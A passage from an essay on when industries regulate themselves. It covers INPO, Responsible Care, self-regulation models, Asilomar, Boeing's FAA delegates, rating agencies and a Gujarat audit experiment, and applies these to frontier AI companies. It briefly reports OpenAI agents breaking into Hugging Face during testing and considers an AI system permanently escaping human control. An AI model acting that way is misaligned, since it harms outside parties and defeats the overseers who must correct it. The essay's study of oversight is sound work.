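Nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, because every utility joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this makes such programmes hard to evaluate in any concentrated industry. Without that comparison, a trend can be misleading. The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in the first years of Responsible Care, and if every chemical company had been a member, the association could have claimed the credit. Researchers could tell that the programme had probably not helped only because some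 companies hadn't joined.

It is even harder to show that INPO prevented meltdowns. If each of about 100 reactors had a 1-in-3,000 chance of melting down every year, there would be one meltdown on average over 30 years, but a 37% chance of none. So the reactors could run for 30 years without a meltdown even if the risk were one that few people would accept.

Injury rates and other everyday indicators don't reliably measure the risk of a major accident. In 2009 BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that managers had paid attention to slips and sprains while neglecting the risk of a catastrophe. INPO's inspectors examine the systems that prevent major accidents, so this criticism applies less to their reports than to the nuclear industry's published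 statistics, but outsiders can read only the statistics.

Much of the praise for INPO also comes from people close to it. Its chief executive and Zack Pate, then its chairman emeritus, presented its history to the oil spill commission in August 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

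INPO probably made plants safer. The best evidence is Peach Bottom, where its inspectors found the problems early, refused to accept the company's assurances and helped remove the people responsible. Responsible Care has no comparable case. It is unknown how much of the nuclear industry's overall improvement is due to INPO.

### An INPO for oil?

In April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in American waters. The commission that investigated the disaster recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement stronger government regulation.

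The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote safety standards for the industry. The commission did not doubt API's technical expertise, but API was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The Department of the Interior often adopted these standards as federal regulations, so a weak API standard could become law.

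API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. Many of the same companies already worked under such systems in the North Sea. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. That comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to API, but it suggests the companies knew how to operate more safely than American rules required.

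The commission concluded that the new institute had to be separate from API. INPO follows the same principle, and wrote in its 2007 report that promoting nuclear power to the public or legislators would undermine its objectivity. The commission's staff also wanted the institute to be able to give rewards and impose sanctions, according to Insurance Journal (2010).

Copying INPO would have been difficult even with a well-designed institute. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, while drilling rigs move between very different wells and use technology that companies want to hide from competitors. The oil industry also has many more companies, from global giants to small independents, and these companies worried that cooperating on safety might expose them to antitrust claims. But the commission observed that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented until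 the Three Mile Island accident frightened them into working together.

Insurance gave the oil companies a weaker incentive to regulate themselves. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic and other damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million in most cases, while the BP spill cost tens of billions. When Congress considered raising the cap, small operators objected that they could not afford the premiums. But the government controls the oil under the seabed, so it could put strong pressure on companies by refusing to lease it to those that stayed out of the institute.

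API protested that a "single incident" should not cast doubt on the entire industry and said it was developing its own deepwater safety programme, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. Later that month the campaign group Oil Change International reported, in *Compromised API set for key safety role*, that the industry was going ahead despite the commission's warning. The commission had reason to worry about how long such an effort would last. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, oil companies promised to pay for research into cleaning up spills, but they let the promise lapse as memories of the accident faded.

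The table compares the three industries, with nuclear power and offshore oil as they stood around 2010.

| | Chemicals: Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear power: INPO | Offshore oil: API and the proposed institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 members, and many more companies outside | 26 utilities, all of them members | Many, from global giants to small independents |
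| Shared reputation | The public blamed the whole industry, but routine pollution attracted less notice than accidents | One serious accident could threaten every utility | One spill led to a drilling moratorium for the industry |
| Who checked compliance | Each company assessed itself | Teams of INPO staff and employees of other utilities | The proposed institute would have audited companies |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, then possible suspension | Commission staff wanted the institute to have them |
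| Secrecy | Self-assessments went to the association, but federal law made emissions public | Grades hidden from the public | Companies feared revealing technology to competitors |
| Regulator | No agency enforced the codes | The NRC inspected plants and could close them | The Interior Department relied on API's standards, but could refuse leases |
| Insurer | No role in the programme | Saw the grades and set premiums accordingly | Would have received audit scores under the commission's proposal |

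## Under what conditions do companies hold themselves to strict rules?

Nuclear utilities listened to INPO partly because a federal agency could close their reactors and their insurer could cancel their cover. They faced a *background threat*, which is the prospect that government, insurers or courts will impose something worse if self-regulation fails. A company that believes such a threat may adopt rules it would not otherwise choose, but it has little reason to do more than the threat requires.

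### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that supporters of a law have to spend money and effort organising, hiring lobbyists and keeping up the pressure on legislators. The companies move first by voluntarily reducing the harm, and their opponents then decide whether a campaign is still worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would prevent $100 million of harm and cost the companies $20 million. A campaign for the law costs $30 million and is sure to succeed. If the companies do nothing, their opponents will campaign. But if the companies prevent slightly more than $70 million of the harm on their own, the law would prevent less than $30 million more, which is not enough to justify the cost of a campaign.

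Both sides may prefer this outcome. The public gets $70 million of protection without a campaign, which is worth as much to it as getting $100 million of protection after spending $30 million on one. If the first precautions cost only $10 million, the companies save half of what the law would have cost them. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which voluntary action leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of lobbying is included.

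Companies have to do more when a campaign is cheaper. If it cost $90 million, they could stop after preventing $10 million of harm. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with data on toxic chemical releases, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown more. The result fits the theory, although places with more conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or more demanding customers.

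But voluntary action can prevent a better law. Suppose the campaigners suffer only half the harm and ignore the rest. The law is then worth $50 million to them, and the companies can get them to drop the campaign by preventing $40 million of harm. The law would have been better for society, because its benefits exceeded the costs of the campaign and compliance by $50 million.

The threat may also be temporary. A disaster might make campaigning cheap for a year, and the companies might respond with $70 million of precautions. Once the public loses interest and a campaign costs $90 million again, the companies can let most of those precautions lapse, whereas a law would stay in force until someone repealed it. Oil companies similarly stopped funding the clean-up research they had promised after the Exxon Valdez spill.

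Some voluntary agreements have no serious threat behind them. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) describes programmes in which a government offers companies good publicity and a little technical help if they meet environmental goals. Lyon shows that these programmes may be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, whereas earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation.

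### An industry body that polices its members

A company that fears a law can change its own conduct, but an industry body also has to decide how hard to look for cheating by the members who fund it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies this choice in financial markets.

In one model, a broker invests a customer's money and only the broker sees the result, so he can falsely report a failure and keep the profit. Customers can make honesty worthwhile by paying a large fee for success, or an investigator can check a share of the reported failures. More investigations reduce the fee needed to keep brokers honest, so an industry body that serves brokers prefers fewer investigations than customers would choose.

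A government that acts in customers' interests can also investigate, but at a higher cost. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the industry body chooses its policy first and the government sees it before responding. The body then investigates just enough to keep the government out.

van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, gives a worked example in which an investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the industry body. With no government threat, the body investigates 32% of reported failures, which gives brokers a payoff of 17 and customers a payoff of 7. If the government can respond, the body has these options:

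| Share the body investigates | Share the government then investigates | Brokers' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | None | 11 | 13 |

The body does best by investigating 67% itself. The government investigates nobody, but if it gave up its power to investigate, the body would go back to investigating 32%.

This result holds only if the government can see what the body does. Van Koten asks what happens if the government hears only an announcement and learns the truth later. The body would like to announce 67% and carry out 32%. A government that expects this will investigate 32% itself. But the body then does better by investigating nothing, which raises the brokers' payoff from 10 to 14. A government that expects that will investigate 67%, and the body still does best by investigating nothing. Brokers end up with 8 and customers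 with 6, and both are worse off because the government cannot rely on the announcement.

Van Koten tested the prediction on 72 people in a Prague laboratory. They played the two roles for ten rounds, choosing at the same time. Fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome in the first three rounds, but 75–85% did in the last few. Two variations of the game, with 72 people each, followed the same pattern. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (van Koten and Ortmann, 2016) reports an earlier experiment that supported the original model, in which the government sees the body's choice first. The experimenters set the payoffs, so these results show how people respond to such incentives, but not whether real industry bodies face them.

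Van Koten suggests a fairly modest remedy. The government should check that the industry body carries out the policy it announced, and punish it if it doesn't, but need not repeat the industry's inspections.

### Evidence from factories and share prices

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a promise to self-regulate leads to better conduct. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government.

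Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The finding about explicit threats may not contradict the models, because a threat against one company differs from regular inspection of a whole industry. A company already in trouble can make a promise to obtain leniency and then not keep it. Regular inspection gives every company a continuing reason to comply. The companies that volunteered without a threat may also have already meant to improve, which would make their promises look more effective than they were.

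Companies also fear one another's accidents. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than the recalling company's, according to a study cited in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). Barnett and King looked for the same effect among 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They measured how other companies' shares moved over the five days after each of 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme.

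Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it reduced them by about 1.1%, not far below the 1.4% that the company responsible lost in an average accident over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies was negligible.

Chemical companies therefore had a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety. Their joint programme seems to have protected them, but it may have done so by reassuring investors. Members gave thousands of plant tours and their association spent millions of dollars on advertising, but the pollution studies found that members did not clean up any faster than non-members.

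Barnett and King also found that an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed, and that non-members benefited as much as members. A company could therefore enjoy the better reputation without doing any of the work. The timing does not prove the programme was responsible, since investors might have stopped thinking about Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for a gradual decline and found no significant sign of one, but they had only one disaster and one programme to study.

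### The scientists who paused

In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique developed in the early 1970s for combining DNA from different organisms. No one had been hurt, but some feared that a modified microbe would escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Scientists around the world complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on safety precautions that allowed the work to resume.

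Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they were not careful, "there would be others who would step in", as one of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025). These others would know less about the field and be less sympathetic to the scientists' enthusiasm.

The agreement at Asilomar was not binding. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded much of the research, issued guidelines that drew on the agreement, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Scientists had proposed the rules, but a public agency decided on them and could enforce them. Companies that took no money from NIH did not have to follow them.

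Commercial pressure was still weak when scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Genentech, which made the technique into a business, was founded the following year. Stanford University was already seeking a patent, and at least one of the conference's organisers knew about it. But a pause of several months set most researchers back little, especially when their rivals had paused too. Researchers also had a personal reason to be careful, since anyone who handled a dangerous microbe would probably be among the first to catch it.

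Critics object to how the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem. Twenty-five years after the meeting, one of the four non-scientists who attended brought many of its leaders back to discuss it with historians, officials and ethicists. They agreed that Asilomar had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately limited it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The agenda left out whether anyone should alter human genes or use the technique to make weapons, and biologists have no more authority on those questions than any other citizen.

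Asilomar's organisers can reply that a wider debate might never have reached an agreement on safety. That is a good defence for a meeting of a few days, but a weaker one for a permanent system. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes Asilomar as a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves, and suggests that following it may win the public's acquiescence. Scientists who choose the questions can keep the public out even if they answer them honestly.

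No epidemic followed Asilomar, but the dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that the scientists were willing to stop their experiments than that their rules worked. It is weak evidence about how companies would behave, because they lose customers and investors when they stop.

### Six conditions, applied to AI

These models and cases suggest six conditions that make strict self-regulation more likely:

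1. *Shared loss.* One company's failure hurts the others, so they have a reason to correct it.
2. *Few members.* The companies can watch one another, and none can easily stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint.
3. *Observable conduct.* Somebody other than the company can see whether it follows the rules.
4. *Real sanctions.* A company that breaks the rules loses something it values.
5. *A believable threat.* Government, insurers or courts are able and willing to act if the industry doesn't.
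6. *Survivable failures.* Accidents are serious enough to teach the industry something and small enough to leave it time to change.

INPO met most of these conditions, although the public could not see the grades it gave. The frontier AI industry has few companies, but it has hardly any sanctions, and its worst failures might not be survivable. It meets the other conditions only partly.

The AI companies share some of the losses from an accident at any one of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the head of a rival company responded with a plan for the whole industry, and politicians often talk about the companies as a group. A catastrophe could lead governments to restrict all of them. But an accident at one company might send its customers to a rival that seems more careful. If the public blames the whole industry, the companies may find it cheaper to reassure people than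 to improve safety, as the chemical companies apparently did.

The number of companies is more encouraging. The voluntary accord of September 2026 took only six, compared with 26 utilities in INPO. But the utilities hardly competed with one another, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose business to the other five or to developers outside the accord, including Chinese ones. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law unless the government approved it.

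Anyone with access to a released model can test it, much as anyone could buy a cigarette and see whether it burned to the end. But customers cannot see how a company trained the model, which dangerous results it found, or how it uses more capable models internally. The risk may also arise before a model is released, as it did with the agents that OpenAI was still testing.

A published safety framework therefore resembles the announcement in van Koten's model. The company may intend to follow its framework, but a government that cannot check whether it does has no good reason to leave the job to the company. The accord's external auditors could help if they can see unreleased models and if someone other than the company chooses them, which the accord leaves open.

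Companies that break their promises currently face almost no sanctions. The accord contains no penalties, and OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Researchers can resign, which hurts a company that competes for talent, but resignations depend on what individual employees know and care about. Nvidia signed the accord and could in principle refuse to sell chips to a company that broke its promises, but it makes its money by selling chips, and none of the accord's four measures requires it to refuse.

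The threat of government action is stronger than it was in 2023 but still not very believable. States have passed laws, and the companies' executives have asked Congress for binding rules, but the president and the Speaker of the House prefer voluntary commitments. The accord looks more like one of Lyon's weak agreements than a concession to a government about to impose stricter rules.

A threat also requires a government that can carry it out. The industry body in DeMarzo's model gives way because it knows the government would otherwise investigate. If officials cannot evaluate a frontier model, companies have less reason to worry about government inspections. Hiring people who can would strengthen the threat, even if they never had to take over the companies' work. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, could weaken the threat. A federal law that replaced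 the states' rules with voluntary standards would remove the most active source of pressure on the companies.

The condition that failures be survivable worries people most, because in other industries strict rules have usually followed disasters. The nuclear industry reorganised itself after Three Mile Island, and San Diego's electricity company became careful after a deadly fire. In both cases people survived to learn from the accident, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to write better rules afterwards.

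If a tenth of serious AI failures were irreversible and the industry adopted strict rules only after three serious failures, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of the three was irreversible. Nobody knows the true proportion, and people who doubt that AI could escape control would put it near zero. They can point out that AI systems also fail in small ways, which gives developers many chances to learn. The Hugging Face incident, for example, hurt no one but still changed the public debate.

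However, small failures help only if the industry finds out about them and they resemble the large ones. A company can fix frequent, minor errors and still be unprepared for a rare catastrophe, as BP was before the explosion at its Texas City refinery. Hugging Face was an outside victim that could report what had happened to it. Other companies might learn about a similar failure inside a developer's own computers only if that developer chose to tell them.

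## What happens when the company pays the people who check it?

A government that cannot see inside a company can require outside checks, but employing enough qualified inspectors is expensive. Governments therefore often let the company hire its own checker, or they appoint some of the company's employees to check on the government's behalf. In both cases, the checker relies on the company for income. How much damage this does depends partly on who can dismiss the checker and who sees the results.

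### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new American airliner and is responsible for confirming that each finished aircraft matches that design. For more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work to people in the industry. Delegation came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

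The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report is based on Boeing's internal documents, and a technical review the FAA had commissioned reached similar conclusions about delegation.

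The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers, but each had a contact at the agency. A new programme, fully in force by 2009, let the FAA authorise a whole company, which then chose its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. They dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly because the FAA wanted to handle fewer enquiries. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

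The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature was software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

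The committee found four cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
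- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated again and again. Boeing found no violation of any requirement and made minor changes.
- In 2017 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with an alert that did not work. The alert should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed.

Some of this silence broke no rule, because the representatives weren't required to pass on every concern. In Boeing's 2016 survey of them, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. By the time the FAA settled a series of enforcement cases with Boeing in 2015, it had already found that some representatives were serving Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's.

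Yet the representatives were not simply corrupt. In 2015 one of them asked colleagues at Boeing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what happened in both crashes. They largely dismissed his concern, and the FAA never heard about it.

The FAA might have missed the danger even with better information. It had about two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the work. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign and did not ask enough questions to find out.

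Even when FAA officials had the facts, they did not always resist Boeing. The committee found that senior FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, once over rudder cables on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the safety staff replied.

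### The case for delegation

The FAA would struggle to do this work alone. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than any visiting inspector could. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. The FAA could hire more people, but to match a manufacturer's expertise on every system, it would have to duplicate much of the manufacturer's engineering department.

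Flying also became extremely safe while manufacturers were doing most of the checking. The House Transportation Committee reports that American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This record is strong evidence that checking is not always worthless when the company being checked pays for it.

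But the record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and many of the aircraft were designed before the new programme began. It also covers only American airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes. The committee thought the long run of safe years had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The industry also helped shape the arrangement. In 2012 the FAA set up a committee on certification, with one chair from the agency and one from Boeing. The FAA expanded delegation after receiving the committee's recommendations. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to move engineers from checking designs early to auditing them afterwards. They argued that late audits would probably miss unsafe features, and that any they found would already be on planes in service.

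### What changed at Boeing

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve the people a company chooses to check its aircraft on the agency's behalf. They may contact the FAA directly, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work, but Boeing still employs and pays them.

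The FAA separately stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final check on each new aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return this power to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that a government inspector general later found no objective basis for the attempt, which for the 787 rested on three inspections. The FAA kept the power for longer after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

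In May 2025 the FAA renewed, for three years, Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued all the certificates for both models, while the FAA continues to inspect and audit its production.

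Alternating the weeks was a much better test than three inspections. If Boeing's staff had been overlooking faults, the FAA should have found more of them in its own weeks. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching, so they may have been more careful than they will be later. The announcement also gives no figures. The certificate confirms only that an aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. A 737 MAX built exactly to its design would still have been dangerous in 2018, because the fault was in the design.

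### Shopping for a rating

Boeing could not take its aircraft to a more lenient regulator, but banks that issued mortgage securities could choose which credit-rating agency to pay for a rating. The banks bundled large numbers of home loans into these securities and sold them to investors, few of whom examined the loans. The investors relied on the ratings instead. The top rating, triple-A, meant that an agency considered default very unlikely.

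Moody's, one of the two largest rating agencies, gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, more than half of those it rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The 2011 Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that, from July 2007, Moody's and the other leading agency, Standard & Poor's, cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on such securities to junk. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or issued warnings on more than 8,000 securities.

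Letting a bank choose its rating agency can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bank has a risky security, and each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating it triple-A. If someone else assigns the agency, the bank gets a false triple-A 20% of the time. If the bank can ask all three and publish only the best rating, it gets one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), provided the mistakes are independent.

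The rating agencies also had a reason to relax their standards, because a strict agency would lose customers to a lenient one. Between 2002 and 2007 the three largest doubled their combined revenue to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Insurance Journal reported in 2011 that the agencies failed to act when their own staff warned them that the mortgage market was deteriorating. The building-products certifier criticised after the Grenfell fire also feared losing manufacturers' business.

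Mass downgrades do not prove that fees caused the bad ratings. Many people who earned nothing from ratings also failed to foresee the collapse in house prices, and the commission found that both banks and agencies had trusted mathematical models too much. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that provide better evidence. One found that the team monitoring existing ratings at an agency was more accurate than the team that brought in business. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

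Reforms left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront, so that less of their income would depend on the result. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could sell to companies they rated, but Insurance Journal reported the following year that the Act did little to change who pays for ratings. The Senate subcommittee wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to rank agencies by accuracy. A ranking would help only if investors avoided securities rated by the worst agencies, because issuers would still choose which agency to hire.

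Companies can also seek out lenient public regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the government had let financial firms pick their preferred regulators, which it called "a race to the weakest supervisor".

### An experiment in Gujarat

It is hard to tell from Boeing or the rating agencies what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the checkers. Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by changing the rules for some factories and not others.

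Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the system had safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could disqualify those who cheated, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

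A factory could buy an audit report for less than it cost to take the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently making up readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities over two years, 2009 and 2010. Half of them, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

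1. *Assignment.* The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a factory could not replace its auditor.
2. *Payment.* The auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
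4. *Accuracy bonuses.* In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also made secret back-checks at some of the factories still using the old system, to see how honestly auditors reported under it. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

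Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules, and not just from more honest firms joining the scheme. It was incomplete, since auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

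Around six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

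The experiment tested the four changes only as a bundle, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonuses helped in the second year, but it did not come from a randomized comparison. They also argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying the auditor extra on the side. With back-checks alone, factories would still hire the auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Randomly assigning auditors to factories would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

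The result may not carry over to other industries. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a pool works when regulated companies fund it and try to influence how it is run. The experiment also lasted only two years, which gave factories and auditors little time to find ways around the new rules.

### Five choices to keep apart

Critics usually ask who pays the checker, but these cases involve at least five separate choices:

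| | Boeing's representatives during the MAX's certification | Credit ratings before 2008 | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Boeing | The issuer | The factory | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | Boeing | The issuer | The factory | A central pool |
| Who can dismiss? | Boeing as employer; the FAA could end a representative's authority | The issuer could use another agency | The factory; the regulator could disqualify | The regulator, but not the factory |
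| Who rechecks? | An FAA office of about 45 people | Few investors did | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| Who sees the findings? | Boeing, and the FAA if Boeing or its representatives passed them on | Investors | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator |

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, if it pays into a pool or a public authority makes the choice. California takes a middle course, letting its electricity companies choose evaluators from a state-approved list. This keeps out unqualified evaluators, but a company can still choose the most lenient one on the list.

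Who can dismiss the checkers may matter more than who pays them. Under the FAA's older system, manufacturers already paid many of the engineers who acted for the agency. One engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Under the newer system, he said, "That check is no longer there." The House Transportation Committee found that the FAA seldom ended a representative's authority, and that doing so could be slow and difficult. The engineer's account is one person's impression, but it suggests that a company can pay an effective checker if the checker fears the regulator more than the company.

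Removing the company's power to dismiss its auditors also solves only part of the problem. In an experiment where no money was at stake, auditors still favoured the side they were told they worked for. Limiting how long auditors serve may not be enough either. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended making American companies change auditors regularly. Gujarat already had such a rule, and its auditors still faked their readings, perhaps because the next factory would also want a lenient auditor.

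A recheck does not have to cover every reading to deter cheating. An auditor who falsifies one reading has only a 20% chance of having it rechecked, but one who falsifies a reading at each of ten factories has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Deterrence also depends on the consequences of being caught. Auditors in Gujarat risked their bonuses and perhaps their future work, whereas a rating agency that made a mistake in 2006 had usually received its fee long before anyone noticed.

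The last choice, who *sees the findings*, is the cheapest to change. If Boeing's representatives had been required to copy the FAA on their safety concerns, the agency would at least have received the warning about the single sensor without hiring more inspectors. However, sending reports to a regulator is not enough. Gujarat's regulator received every audit under the old system but gave them little attention because it knew they were unreliable.

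The same five choices apply to outside evaluators of AI models, but rechecking their results is harder. Two engineers can measure smoke from the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their results. A second evaluator who wants to repeat a test on an unreleased AI model needs access to the same version, which usually only the developer can provide.

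## Have AI companies kept the safety rules they set themselves?

There are few clear cases of an AI company breaking its own safety rules. But outsiders cannot check compliance with most of these rules, and companies have loosened or reinterpreted some around the time they began to matter.

Suppose a company promises to test every model thoroughly before release. It *breaks* the rule if it releases an untested model, and *rewrites* the rule if it first changes "every model" to "every major model". If the rule is *vague* about what counts as thorough, the company may not need to do either, because it can run one quick test and call it thorough. Outsiders can at least see a rewrite, and there may be good reasons for it, but they may never know whether the company complied with a vague rule.

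### How a safety framework works

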